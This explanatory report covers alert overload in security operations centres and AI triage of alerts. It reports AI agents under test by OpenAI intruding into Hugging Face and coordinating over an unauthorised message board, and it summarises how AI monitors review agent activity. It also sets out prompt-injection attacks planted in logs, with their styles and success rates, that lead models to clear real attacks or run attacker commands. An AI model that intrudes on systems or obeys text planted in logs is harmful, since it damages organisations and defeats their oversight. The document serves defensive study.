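Besides lengthening the queue, a flood of false alarms can interrupt an analyst in the middle of an investigation. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, call an attack that exploits this "informational denial of service". It exhausts a person's attention, much as an ordinary denial-of-service attack exhausts a computer's capacity with useless requests. Huang and Zhu extended their model in *RADAMS* (2021), which is set in the control room of an industrial plant.

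In the model, the attacker sends a sequence of feints and real attacks at random intervals, and each one causes an alert. The operator can't see which alerts are feints, but each alert has imperfect labels, such as where it came from and how critical it appears. A real attack is more likely than a feint to be labeled "high criticality", but some real attacks look minor and some feints look serious.

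The operator inspects one alert at a time and may abandon an inspection to switch to a new alert. Too many new alerts also cause stress, which makes the operator less efficient even without switching. An inspection can therefore end with a verdict (feint or real attack) or remain unfinished, and some alerts are never inspected.

Huang and Zhu's defence makes some alerts less noticeable, for example by removing their sound or displaying them in a lighter colour. Whenever the operator starts inspecting an alert, the software de-emphasises the next few so that the operator can concentrate. In their first paper, the software highlights alerts at fixed intervals. In RADAMS, the number of de-emphasised alerts depends on the labels of the alert being inspected, and the software learns the best number from the results of earlier inspections.

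The benefit is easiest to see in a simplified case from RADAMS. Assume that the operator always switches to a new alert as soon as it is visible, and that the software hides the next $m$ alerts completely. Alerts arrive at random at an average rate $\beta$, and an inspection takes time $d$. If the operator can always reach a verdict given enough time, the probability of finishing is the probability that no more than $m$ alerts arrive during the inspection:

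$$P(\text{finished}) = \sum_{n=0}^{m} e^{-\beta d}\,\frac{(\beta d)^n}{n!}.$$

Suppose an average of two alerts arrive in the time that one inspection takes, so $\beta d = 2$. The formula then gives these results:

| Alerts hidden per inspection | Chance of finishing the inspection | Share of all alerts fully inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 41% | 20% |
| 2 | 68% | 23% |
| 3 | 86% | 21% |

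Hiding alerts lets the operator finish more inspections, but the hidden alerts go uninspected in the meantime. In this example, hiding two alerts gives the best coverage. Hiding a third makes each inspection more reliable, but the operator fully inspects fewer alerts.

If the attacker doubles the arrival rate, the chance of finishing falls to about 2% with no alerts hidden and 43% with three hidden. Doubling the time each alert takes to inspect has the same effect, because $\beta$ and $d$ enter this formula only as the product $\beta d$.

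Huang and Zhu then simulated the full model. De-emphasising alerts reduced the expected cost of the attack by 16% to 20%, depending on the alert's labels. The headline figure of "as much as 20%" is the best of four results. The best policy was to de-emphasise three alerts every time, which was the most the simulation allowed.

The simulation involved no human operators, and its assumptions differ greatly from conditions in a SOC. Alerts arrived every 6 to 15 seconds on average, and the slowest type took an average of 20 seconds to inspect, compared with 13 minutes per ticket in the university SOC. The simulation charged $300 for every alert the operator didn't finish, whether it was a feint or a real attack. The operator earned an extra $100 or $500 for identifying a real attack, so missing one was worse than missing a feint, but the difference was much smaller than it would be in a serious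 breach. The 20% figure depends on these dollar amounts and isn't a forecast for a real SOC.

The best policy also changed as Huang and Zhu raised the penalty for an unfinished alert. It de-emphasised fewer alerts after one labelled low-criticality, but still de-emphasised three after one labelled high-criticality.

### What limits the attacker

In the model, sending attacks faster does more harm to the defender but also costs the attacker more, which Huang and Zhu call the "attacker's dilemma". They simulated an attacker with a budget of $270 a day, and each real attack cost four cents.

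The attacker did the most damage with a roughly equal mix of feints and real attacks when a feint took half the resources of a real attack. When a feint took only a tenth, more feints always meant more damage. Once feints made up more than 80% of the attacks, the defence no longer helped.

A higher share of cheap feints also let the attacker send more attacks for the same money. The model's figures imply about one attack every 7 seconds when half are feints and one every 3.6 seconds when 80% are. The defence may therefore have failed because attacks came faster as well as because a larger share of them were feints.

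This is a serious limitation, because real attacks are much rarer in practice than in the simulation, as Yang and colleagues' data showed. But the result suggests that defenders benefit from making decoys harder to produce, as Snort's developers did when they required an established connection.

### Why a fixed ranking is easy to exploit

Most SOCs rank alerts by severity and start at the top. This works well when the ranking reflects the true risk and nobody is trying to exploit it. But an attacker who knows the ranking can choose an attack whose alerts the SOC rarely reaches.

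Suppose a SOC receives 100 alerts of type A and 100 of type B, and can inspect 100 in total. The attacker can carry out one attack, which causes a single alert of either type. A missed type A attack does three units of damage, and a missed type B attack does one. The table shows the expected damage under four policies:

| Alerts inspected | Type A attack | Type B attack | Attacker's best result |
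|---|---|---|---|
| All of type A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All of type B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 50 of each, at random | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 75 of A and 25 of B, at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the defender inspects every type A alert because those attacks are worse, the attacker chooses type B and is never caught. The last policy is best because both attacks have the same expected damage under it, so knowing the policy doesn't help the attacker. An even random split does worse than the fixed ranking that puts type A first, because it spends too many inspections on the less harmful attack.

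Tong and colleagues apply this reasoning to larger problems. Their attacker knows which alerts are waiting, what the defender has inspected before and how the defender chooses, but not which alerts the next random draw will select. The method starts with a few simple policies for each side and finds the best mixture of them. It then uses reinforcement learning to look for a better policy for each side in response to the other's mixture, adds these to the original policies and repeats until neither side can improve much, which took fewer than 15 rounds in their experiments.

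They tested the method with Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, on recorded traffic that included seven kinds of attack. They multiplied the number of false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger network, producing about 92,000 every half hour. Against an attacker who chose the best reply, their policy reduced the defender's losses by about 50% compared with spreading inspections evenly across alert types. Spreading inspections evenly, in turn, did significantly better than following Suricata's built-in priorities.

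The built-in priorities did poorly partly because they were predictable, but also because a fixed ranking can't take advantage of changes in the queue. If an attack sets off several types of alert and one of those types is scarce that day, the defender can check the scarce type with little effort. The learned policy could respond to such differences. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this and how much from randomness.

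The policy also worked well when the defender misjudged the attacker's resources, with losses only about 5% higher. In a second test, on credit card fraud, it usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%. But an earlier game-theoretic method did 8% to 13% better against a less sophisticated attacker who chose the most damaging frauds. A policy designed for an attacker who anticipates the defence can therefore do worse than the alternatives against one who doesn't.

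Tong and colleagues assume that inspecting any one of an attack's alerts will detect it, and that the defender knows the possible attacks and the damage each would do. The false alerts in their tests also come from ordinary traffic, so the tests don't measure how well the policy resists decoys. A SOC could still use the basic idea and reserve some inspections for a random sample of low-ranked alerts. As Tong and colleagues do, it should also always inspect alert types that harmless activity never sets off, since there is little noise to hide them.

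Randomised selection prevents the attacker from picking an alert that the SOC is certain to ignore, but it doesn't give the SOC any more time. If the SOC can inspect 100 of 2,000 alerts and has no way to tell them apart, its chance of reaching any particular one is still 5%.

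## Does an AI reader remove the limit on attention?

A flood of false alarms can hide a real alert because people can open only part of the queue. A language model doesn't get tired after a thousand harmless alerts, and a SOC can run more copies of it when the queue grows. If the model reads every alert, an attacker can't hide one just by adding others.

Published speeds make it plausible that an AI reader removes the limit on attention. Zhao and colleagues timed several triage methods on a single graphics processor. The slowest, a model that wrote out 8 to 15 steps of reasoning, took 3.9 seconds per alert, which is a rate of about 22,000 alerts a day. At that speed, one processor could get through the supercomputing centre's 13,800 daily alerts in 15 hours. The centre's nine staff could not have examined that many one by one.

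Someone still has to respond to what the model finds. The model also costs money to run, takes time, and may make poor use of long inputs.

### An intrusion that AI helped to catch

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that triages the company's telemetry first detected the intrusion. Hugging Face did not know at the time whose agents they were, but they turned out to be ones OpenAI was testing.

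Hugging Face then had analysis agents read the log of the attackers' actions. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), came out on 27 July. Hugging Face's replay of the same title covers 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July, in about 6,280 clusters. Grouping alone would not have made the log manageable for people. Reviewing the clusters would have taken about 1,360 hours at 13 minutes each, the time that researchers in the university SOC needed per ticket.

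The case is good evidence that models can process a large log quickly, but weaker evidence that they can triage well during a flood. The analysis agents worked on a log that contained only the attackers' actions, whereas a triage agent has to find those actions among mostly harmless ones. The disclosure also gives no figure for how often the agents mistook a decoy for real damage or the reverse.

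The team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

### What it costs to read everything

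Providers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. The verbose method that Zhao and colleagues tested used about 210 tokens per alert. Their own system, which writes only three to five short points of reasoning, used 29% fewer tokens. Both methods classify a prepared record, so they need much less text than an agent that searches the SIEM and follows up on what it finds.

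The cost also depends on the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and manages its memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a comparison of coding agents in which some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others with the same model. A SOC's cost per alert could differ by a similarly large factor between harnesses.

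Long investigations can cost far more than a SOC could spend on each alert. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to examine the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The credits come to about $300 per transcript, but they also covered experiments and the analysis of messages, so reading a transcript cost less. OpenAI provided the credits free and allowed an unusually high rate of requests.

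An attacker may also try to make AI triage more expensive. MITRE D3FEND's *Excessive Queries* uses the ATLAS definition, in which an attacker sends an AI system an excessive number of otherwise normal queries to overwhelm its capacity and increase its operating costs. MITRE's entry on denial of AI service also covers inputs crafted to require a lot of useless computation. A SOC that pays per use may mainly see a higher bill, while one that runs a model on its own processors will see a longer queue.

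### When the human queue fills first

Whether a SOC runs out of analyst time or computing budget first depends on how much the model costs per alert and what share of alerts it escalates. Suppose the SOC has five analysts who each spend six hours a day on escalated alerts. At 13 minutes per alert, they can handle 138 a day in total. The SOC can also spend $500 a day on its triage agent.

If the agent escalates a share $e$ of alerts and costs $c$ dollars per alert, the two limits on the number of alerts per day are

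$$N_{\text{people}} = \frac{138}{e}, \qquad N_{\text{budget}} = \frac{500}{c}.$$

The table shows which limit the SOC reaches first, and at how many alerts a day. The assumed costs are one cent for a single reading, ten cents for a short investigation and a dollar for a long one.

| Cost per alert | 10% escalated | 1% escalated | 0.1% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 1,380 (people) | 13,800 (people) | 50,000 (budget) |
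| $0.10 | 1,380 (people) | 5,000 (budget) | 5,000 (budget) |
| $1.00 | 500 (budget) | 500 (budget) | 500 (budget) |

The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested escalated between 8.5% and 18.4% of alerts. If an agent costs one cent per alert and escalates 10% of them, the analysts are fully occupied at 1,380 alerts a day, and the SOC has spent only $13.80 of its $500. More computing power would help the analysts only if the agent used it to escalate fewer harmless alerts. If the agent costs a dollar per alert, the SOC runs out of money before the analysts are fully occupied.

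Now suppose the SOC normally gets 1,000 alerts a day and uses the one-cent agent. The agent escalates 100 of them, including one from a real attack, and the analysts review them all. An attacker then triggers 10,000 false alerts, and the agent correctly closes 95% of those. The computing bill rises from $10 to $110, well within the budget. But the other 5% add 500 escalations, and the analysts can open only 138 of the resulting 600.

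If the analysts choose at random, they have a 23% chance of opening the real alert that day. Without the agent, they would choose 138 of 11,000 alerts, and the chance would be 1.3%. The agent makes the SOC about 18 times as likely to find the attack, but the SOC will probably still miss it that day.

The analysts could keep up with the flood only if the agent escalated no more than 38 of the 10,000 decoys, or 0.38%. Zhao and colleagues' system overrated the severity of 9.8% of low-risk or harmless alerts, compared with 12.5% for verbose reasoning. The 0.38% target is demanding, although decoys may be easier or harder to recognise than the alerts in that test.

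Zhao and colleagues estimate that their lower error rate saves 260 analyst hours a year in a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day. If nearly all of those alerts are harmless, the lower rate prevents about 270 false escalations a day, so the estimate works out to only about ten seconds saved for each. If each took 13 minutes, the saving would be more than 21,000 hours a year, but analysts would still spend about 212 hours a day on the remaining 980 false escalations.

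The SOC could tell the agent to escalate only stronger cases, but the agent would then close more real attacks. Of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the one that missed the fewest attacks also escalated the most alerts. Zhao and colleagues' system missed 6.5% of high-risk and critical alerts, a rate they consider acceptable if other defences are in place. If the agent closes those alerts, analysts get no chance to correct the error.

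### Fast reading and slow response

An alert waits while the agent or the analyst deals with earlier ones. In a simple queueing model, alerts arrive at random, a single reader handles them one at a time, and the handling time varies around an average $s$. If the reader is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, the average time from arrival to verdict is

$$W = \frac{s}{1-\rho}.$$

A reader who is busy 90% of the time therefore takes ten times as long to finish an alert, including the wait, as the work itself takes. A model that needs four seconds per alert would take 40 seconds, and an analyst who needs 13 minutes would take more than two hours. At 99%, the model would take less than seven minutes and the analyst almost 22 hours. Several analysts who share a queue have shorter waits, but their delays also rise steeply as they approach full capacity.

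According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the attackers carried out 7,677 actions on 11 July and 1,130 two days later. On 11 July, the busiest day, a model that took 3.9 seconds per action would have been busy for about a third of the day. An agent that took 60 seconds, the figure Google gives for its triage agent, would have needed six copies running in parallel. These estimates are averages over a day, which can hide busier periods, and they leave out Hugging Face's ordinary activity, which its monitoring also had to process.

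People may have caused the delay in stopping the intrusion. The attackers entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) cites a SecurityWeek article for the view that the security systems produced warning signs but escalation was too slow.

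Hugging Face's own changes fit that explanation. It improved its alerting so that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. But the disclosure doesn't give the time of the first warning, so it is unclear how long the attackers went unnoticed and how long the warning waited before someone acted on it.

Lorica recommends measuring the time from detection to containment and deciding in advance which containment steps can happen automatically. He cites another intrusion in which AI helped attackers do an estimated two weeks of work in less than ten hours. Flagging such an attack in four seconds helps little if the person who can revoke the stolen credentials doesn't see the message until the next morning.

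### What to give up under overload

When more alerts arrive than the analysts can handle, the SOC can let them wait, discard some or review a sample. In the earlier flood, the analysts could handle only 138 of the 600 escalations.

Queueing keeps every alert but delays its review. A one-day flood leaves 462 escalations unread. The SOC can normally read only 38 more escalations a day than it receives, so it needs about 12 days to clear the backlog. If the analysts work in order of arrival, an alert that arrives just after the flood waits more than three days. Starting with the newest alerts would avoid that delay, but the real alert from the day of the flood might then wait longest.

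Dropping the 462 lowest-ranked escalations lets the analysts keep up with new work. This is a good choice if the agent ranks alerts accurately, but any real attack among those dropped will be missed.

Sampling gives every escalation the same 23% chance of review. No type of attack is certain to escape, but even the most alarming case has a 77% chance of going unread. The SOC can combine ranking and sampling, for example by reviewing the 100 highest-ranked escalations and a random 38 of the other 500. The real alert is then certain to be reviewed if it ranks in the top 100, and otherwise has a 7.6% chance.

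If the agent can't keep up, the SOC can also reduce the processing done on each alert. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a conventional machine-learning classifier took 1.9 seconds per alert and graded 82.1% correctly, while the verbose language model took twice as long and graded 90.1% correctly. Switching to the classifier during a flood would double the number of alerts the system could process but nearly double the share it got wrong.

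The SOC also needs a rule for alerts that the agent does not finish assessing. A timeout is not evidence that an alert is harmless, so the alert should stay open, marked as unassessed.

### How much text a model can use well

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If each of the 17,613 actions in the Hugging Face log takes 100 tokens, the whole log is about 1.8 million tokens. A model with a one-million-token window would then have to read it in at least two parts.

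Splitting a log can separate records that are only meaningful together. In the login example, the failed attempts could end up in one part and the successful one in the next. Reading each alert separately keeps the input short but makes this problem worse. The agent can search for related records, but it has to work out what to search for.

Another option is compaction, in which the harness replaces older text with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test called ConPACT, in which summaries kept an average of 17% of the constraints users had set. Agents usually did worse with these summaries than with no compaction. For a triage agent, a lost constraint could be an instruction never to close alerts about administrator accounts.

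Compaction doesn't have to lose this information. In the same test, a separate step that extracted the constraints and kept them outside the summary preserved most of them. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, coding agents solved as many problems with old tool results replaced by short placeholders as they did with summaries, and the placeholders cost less. Shah and Kathrotia infer that constraints are lost because the text is rewritten, not because it is shortened.

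Models can also struggle to find the important step in a long record. Who&When is a set of logs from failed tasks that several agents had worked on together. The best of three early methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Models with long context windows did poorly at locating errors in TRAIL, a set of human-annotated agent records. Later methods have done better on Who&When, so 14.2% isn't a good estimate for current systems.

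Missing information causes errors even when the input is short. Zhao and colleagues tested their system on alerts they had deliberately damaged. Its accuracy was about 94% on intact alerts, 88.4% when half of the log fields were cut short, and 84.2% when three or more important fields were missing. Unfamiliar data caused a larger drop, to 72.1% on a separate collection of network attacks. Further training with examples from that collection raised accuracy on it to 85.2%.

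These experiments support giving a model complete, relevant records and protecting its instructions from summarisation, but they don't directly measure the effect of decoys. A test of that would keep the attack the same and vary the amount of harmless log data around it, both with related alerts grouped in one input and with each alert on its own.

### When the logs come from AI agents

Developers now use AI to monitor other AI agents, which creates the same kind of review problem. A coding agent can run thousands of commands in a task, and a company may run many agents at once. The monitor has to select which records a person should see.

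OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. Activation probes first check a model's internal activity for warning signs. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and then people respond.

Layers of review can save a lot of money if the first ones are cheap and stop most of the harmless records. For example, a filter might cost a hundredth of a cent per record and pass 1% of records to a ten-cent reviewer, for an average cost of 0.11 cents per record. But the reviewer never sees an attack that the filter misses, unless the developer also sends the reviewer a random sample of the other records.

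OpenAI also reported that its monitor read tens of millions of records of internal coding work over an earlier five-month period, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations caused moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can review. If the monitor had escalated 1% of even ten million records, people would have received more than 650 alerts a day.

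The low number of alerts could mean that serious problems were rare or that the monitor missed some. OpenAI says the monitor caught every case that employees had reported separately, as well as some they had not. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice. The monitor reviewed actions after they happened, but SecurityBrief writes that faster monitoring could eventually allow checks before an agent acts. These checks would slow the agent's work, so developers may accept a less thorough review.

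Researchers often compare such monitors under a fixed budget for human review. METR's investigation shows how hard it can be to stay within that budget. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on what they called "often-unreliable AI agents."

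The investigators still had to check what the records meant. They first took "PHASEONE" for a project phase and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. In one analysis, they also merged two categories of message because their AI classifier was especially unreliable at telling them apart.

For one question, a random sample of 30 agents included nine that had received tasks traced back to a central coordinator. This shows that such tasks were common, although the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%. A sample of 30 is much less useful for finding rare events. If only one of the 1,300 transcripts contained a crucial action, the sample would have about a 2% chance of including it.

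Some checks can run without a model reading the transcript. Shah and Kathrotia argue that ordinary records of agent activity omit important information, such as which approval allowed an action and whether a summary dropped an instruction. They built a harness that records these details and applies fixed checks, such as comparing identifiers before and after compaction. Most types of check took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds, and the slowest took 82. The records need about half a megabyte of storage per thousand steps.

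Shah and Kathrotia tested their harness on 120 normal runs and 120 with deliberate faults. The fixed checks found 91.7% of the faults, and adding model-based checks raised this to 98.3%, with no false alarms in either case. A standard activity log revealed only 23.3% of the faults and caused false alarms on 35% of normal runs. But they chose both the faults and the information the harness records, so the results don't show how it would perform against problems they didn't anticipate.

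Better logs could reduce the number of alerts people have to review as well as the computing bill. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which general rules, applied to old agent logs, caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps. At 1,000 harmless runs a day, that would be 293 false alarms, more than twice what the five analysts in the earlier example could review. Shah and Kathrotia's design doesn't protect against an attacker who floods the harness with events, which they list as an open problem.

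## Can text planted in logs mislead an AI reader?

Text planted in logs can lead a language model to clear a real attack, blame harmless activity, leave its analysis unfinished or take a harmful action. In published tests, the success rate ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, its task and the planted text. An attacker who can do this doesn't need to flood the queue, because the model reads the important record and still reaches the wrong conclusion.

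### Instructions and false evidence

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes indirect prompt injection, which plants instructions for a model to follow, from false evidence, which is meant to mislead it about the facts. The paper concerns digital forensics, in which investigators examine seized computers and phones. A falsified timestamp can mislead any human or AI reader who takes it at face value, but a planted instruction works only on a reader that obeys the text it is supposed to analyse.

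If a planted note calls a file irrelevant, a human examiner will see a claim to check, but a model may skip the file as if its user had asked it to. Breitinger and colleagues conclude that a defender can't tell from the content alone whether a model will treat such a note as data or as an instruction, because both reach the model in the same form.

Many detectors look for instructions, so they can miss false claims planted in logs. DataSentinel, for example, gives a model a test instruction and flags any input that stops the model from following it. A false claim doesn't interfere with this test, so DataSentinel doesn't flag it.

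False claims may also be less effective than instructions. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) added misleading comments to 100 code samples, including claims that security staff had already audited the code. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models. However, a code reviewer can check a comment against the code, whereas a triage agent may have only a short log record and so could be easier to fool.

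A demonstration by Breitinger and colleagues shows why access to other evidence matters. They planted a note on a disk image claiming that two photographs of rhinoceroses showed a different animal, with an instruction to change the label. A small model running on a local computer had tools that returned only text, so it could not view the photographs, and it reported that there were no rhinoceros pictures. When the researchers gave it a tool for viewing images, it identified the contradiction. Adding the tool did not fix the problem for the other model they tried.

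The note contained both a claim and an instruction, so the demonstration doesn't show which one changed the answer. Most research on hostile logs has the same limitation because it tests instructions, alone or mixed with claims, and reveals little about the effect of false evidence on its own.

### Four outcomes

Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, distinguishes four things an attacker can achieve by planting text in telemetry. They differ in how much authority the AI needs to have:

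| Outcome | What the AI does | What it needs to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden attack | Clears a real attack or leaves it out of a summary | Read logs and report |
| False alarm | Reports harmless activity as an attack | Read logs and report |
| Abandoned analysis | Stops early or refuses to continue | Read logs and report |
| Harmful action | Uses its tools against the organisation | Change settings, run commands or send data |

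The SOC misses a hidden attack if it closes the alert on the AI's advice. A false alarm wastes analysts' time, as a decoy does. An abandoned analysis does little damage if the SOC keeps unfinished alerts open, but it can hide an attack if the SOC treats the lack of a result as a sign of safety. Most published measurements concern hidden attacks and harmful actions.

### One model and 48 conditions

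Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, on three tasks. It had to classify log records as malicious or harmless, summarise them, or recommend a response. A program generated the records using the format of two public collections of network attacks. Pandey and Bhujang then added text to one attacker-written field in each malicious record. They used four styles of text:

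- Direct overrides tell the model to disregard its instructions.
- False authority pretends that someone responsible has already cleared the event.
- Imitated structure copies the format of trusted output, so that the model mistakes the attacker's text for part of the system.
- Disguised instructions look like encoded data.

They also compared four model set-ups. The weakest gave the model only the records and a brief description of its role. The second labelled every field as untrusted data, and the third also removed suspicious phrases. The fourth labelled the fields and restricted the model's output to a few fixed answers. The four styles, four set-ups and three tasks make 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious and 80 harmless records.

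The table shows how often the planted text succeeded under the weakest set-up and under the fixed-answer set-up, which had the lowest average success rate.

| Style of planted text | Classification | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitated structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
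| Disguised instruction | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Direct overrides did not change a classification under any set-up. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that developers have trained models to resist this well-known attack. A SOC that tests its triage agent only with direct overrides could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is safe.

Across all styles and tasks, the average success rate fell from 26.6% under the weakest set-up to 11.8% under the fixed-answer one. These averages include the two styles that almost always failed. An attacker who used only the other two would average 50.5% and 23.5%.

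The set-up that worked best on average did not work best against every attack. In classification, labelling the fields as untrusted cut the success rate of false-authority attacks from 68% to 15%. The rate was 22% when suspicious phrases were also removed, and 33% when the answers were restricted. The margin of error is about seven to nine percentage points, so the rise from 15% to 33% is unlikely to be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang think restricting the answers made the model more likely to defer to the false authority, but they did not test this explanation.

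Summaries were the most vulnerable task. Under the weakest set-up, attacks that imitated structure succeeded in 96% of summaries, although no summary was recorded as explicitly labelling the event "benign". The summaries mostly omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A SOC that searched AI summaries for wrong verdicts would miss nearly all of these failures. The count of zero may be too low, however, because the one example that Pandey and Bhujang print describes the event as benign.

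The definition of success was also broader for summaries. A classification counted as a success for the attacker only if the model called an attack benign, while a summary also counted if it left the attack out. This could explain part of the difference between 17% and 96%. In either case, though, an analyst who relies on the summary has no reason to open the original record.

None of the 48 conditions tested the model on malicious records without planted text. The disguised instructions serve as a rough baseline because they never succeeded in any task. This suggests that the model could recognise the attacks and that the other planted text caused most of the errors. The published rates cover only malicious records, so we can't tell whether the stronger set-ups also made the model flag more harmless records.

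### A simulator that failed

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that predicted the outcome of each attack from earlier research on prompt injection. It allowed other researchers to repeat the experiment without paying for a model. Pandey and Bhujang then compared the program's predictions with the real results.

The simulator predicted that direct overrides would make the model clear 92% of malicious records under the weakest set-up, but the real figure was zero. Its prediction for imitated structure in summaries was much closer, at 95% against a real rate of 96%, but it underestimated how well that attack would work against the defences.

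The simulator's predictions were wrong by an average of 30 percentage points for classification, 27 for summaries and 22 for recommendations. Predicting a success rate of zero for every attack would have given average errors of 13, 26 and 13 points. The simulator did worse because it relied on results from older models that were vulnerable to different attacks. Predictions about a newer model based on the gpt-4o-mini results could be wrong for the same reason.

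### Why another study found higher rates

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found that planted text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, about three times the rate Pandey and Bhujang reported. Their LogInject benchmark contains 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 have planted text. They tested three commercial models, and the highest success rate was 88.2%. A variant of the attack designed to get past filters that check each entry separately succeeded 76.4% of the time.

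The two averages cover different attacks. Half of the styles in Pandey and Bhujang's average hardly ever worked, and excluding them raises the average to 50.5%, which removes much of the difference. The rates behind their average range from 0% to 96%, so a study with more summaries and fewer direct overrides could easily have reached 80% with the same model.

The attackers' goals differed too. Pandey and Bhujang counted only failures that helped hide an attack. LogInject also covers false alarms, information leaks and "output hijacking", in which the attacker controls what the model writes. Some of these may be easier to achieve than making a model miss an attack that is visible in the same record. The models, prompts and log data also differed, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

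LogInject's success rate fell to 8.4% when layered defences filtered the input, strengthened the prompt and checked the output. Karanjai and colleagues call this a 90.4% reduction, which implies a starting rate of about 87.5%. That is closer to the 88.2% maximum than to the 83.4% average, so the 8.4% may describe the most vulnerable case rather than all three models together.

This 8.4% isn't directly comparable with Pandey and Bhujang's 11.8% because the defences were different. The 11.8% is also an average over attacks that ranged from 0% to 38%, and an attacker who knows which style works will use it rather than choose one at random. The two figures therefore don't show that good defences let through about a tenth of attacks.

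### From one record to a whole attack

The success rate for a single record can be a poor guide to what happens in a real intrusion. To hide an attack that causes $s$ alerts, the planted text has to work on all of them. If it works on each with probability $q$, and the results are independent, then

$$P(\text{all hidden}) = q^s.$$

If the results for each alert were independent, an attacker would hide all five alerts 15% of the time at the 68% rate for false authority, and 0.4% of the time at a 33% rate. They are probably not independent, because a model that accepts a false claim once is likely to accept it again. In the extreme case where the model always makes the same decision, the chance of hiding all five stays at 68% for false authority. If a triage agent reads the alerts together, the text in one could also affect its judgement of the others.

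Harmful actions follow the opposite rule, since a single success may be enough. If $n$ planted texts reach the agent, the probability that at least one works is

$$P(\text{at least one works}) = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each attempt has an 8.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 58%. A residual success rate that seems tolerable for an agent that drafts summaries could therefore be far too high for one that can change the firewall. Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attacker, but only if something other than the model is checking.

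### How the analyst's request changes the result

In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima tested AI agents that investigate compromised computers. The attacker already controlled the computer, which is more access than Pandey and Bhujang's outsider has. Nakajima planted text meant to make the agent report no threat, then asked for the same investigation in four ways, from a formal request with a fixed answer format to a casual one. Nakajima ran 50 trials for each combination of model and request, for a total of 800.

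| Request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise assessment | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

Qwen3 resisted every attack under one request and none under two others, so a success rate for Qwen3 means very little unless the request is reported with it. The rates also don't rise steadily as the requests become more casual, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well with the most casual request as with the most formal.

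Nakajima credits the fixed format and the clear objective for the low rates in the first row. But that request also told the agent which steps to follow and which signs of trouble to look for. Either could have helped it keep to the task, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Pandey and Bhujang's results also suggest caution, because false authority still succeeded in 33% of classifications when they allowed only fixed answers.

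An automatic triage agent normally receives the same carefully written request every time, so a SOC can test that request and keep using it. An analyst who types quick questions into a chat assistant has less protection against planted text and may not catch the assistant's errors. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the AI had wrongly cleared.

Nakajima also showed an agent raising a false alarm by reporting a legitimate scheduled task as malicious and inventing reasons for it. In other demonstrations, the agent ran commands for the attacker, spread the intrusion to another machine and sent data out of the network. The 800 trials measured only hidden attacks, so we don't know how reliably these other manipulations work.

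### When the agent can run commands

More evidence on harmful actions comes from debugging agents, which read a company's cloud logs to find and repair faults. They don't do security triage, but they read similar records and often have permission to make changes. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models 32 logs with planted commands and 10 harmless logs, five times each. The test system intercepted every command, so none did damage.

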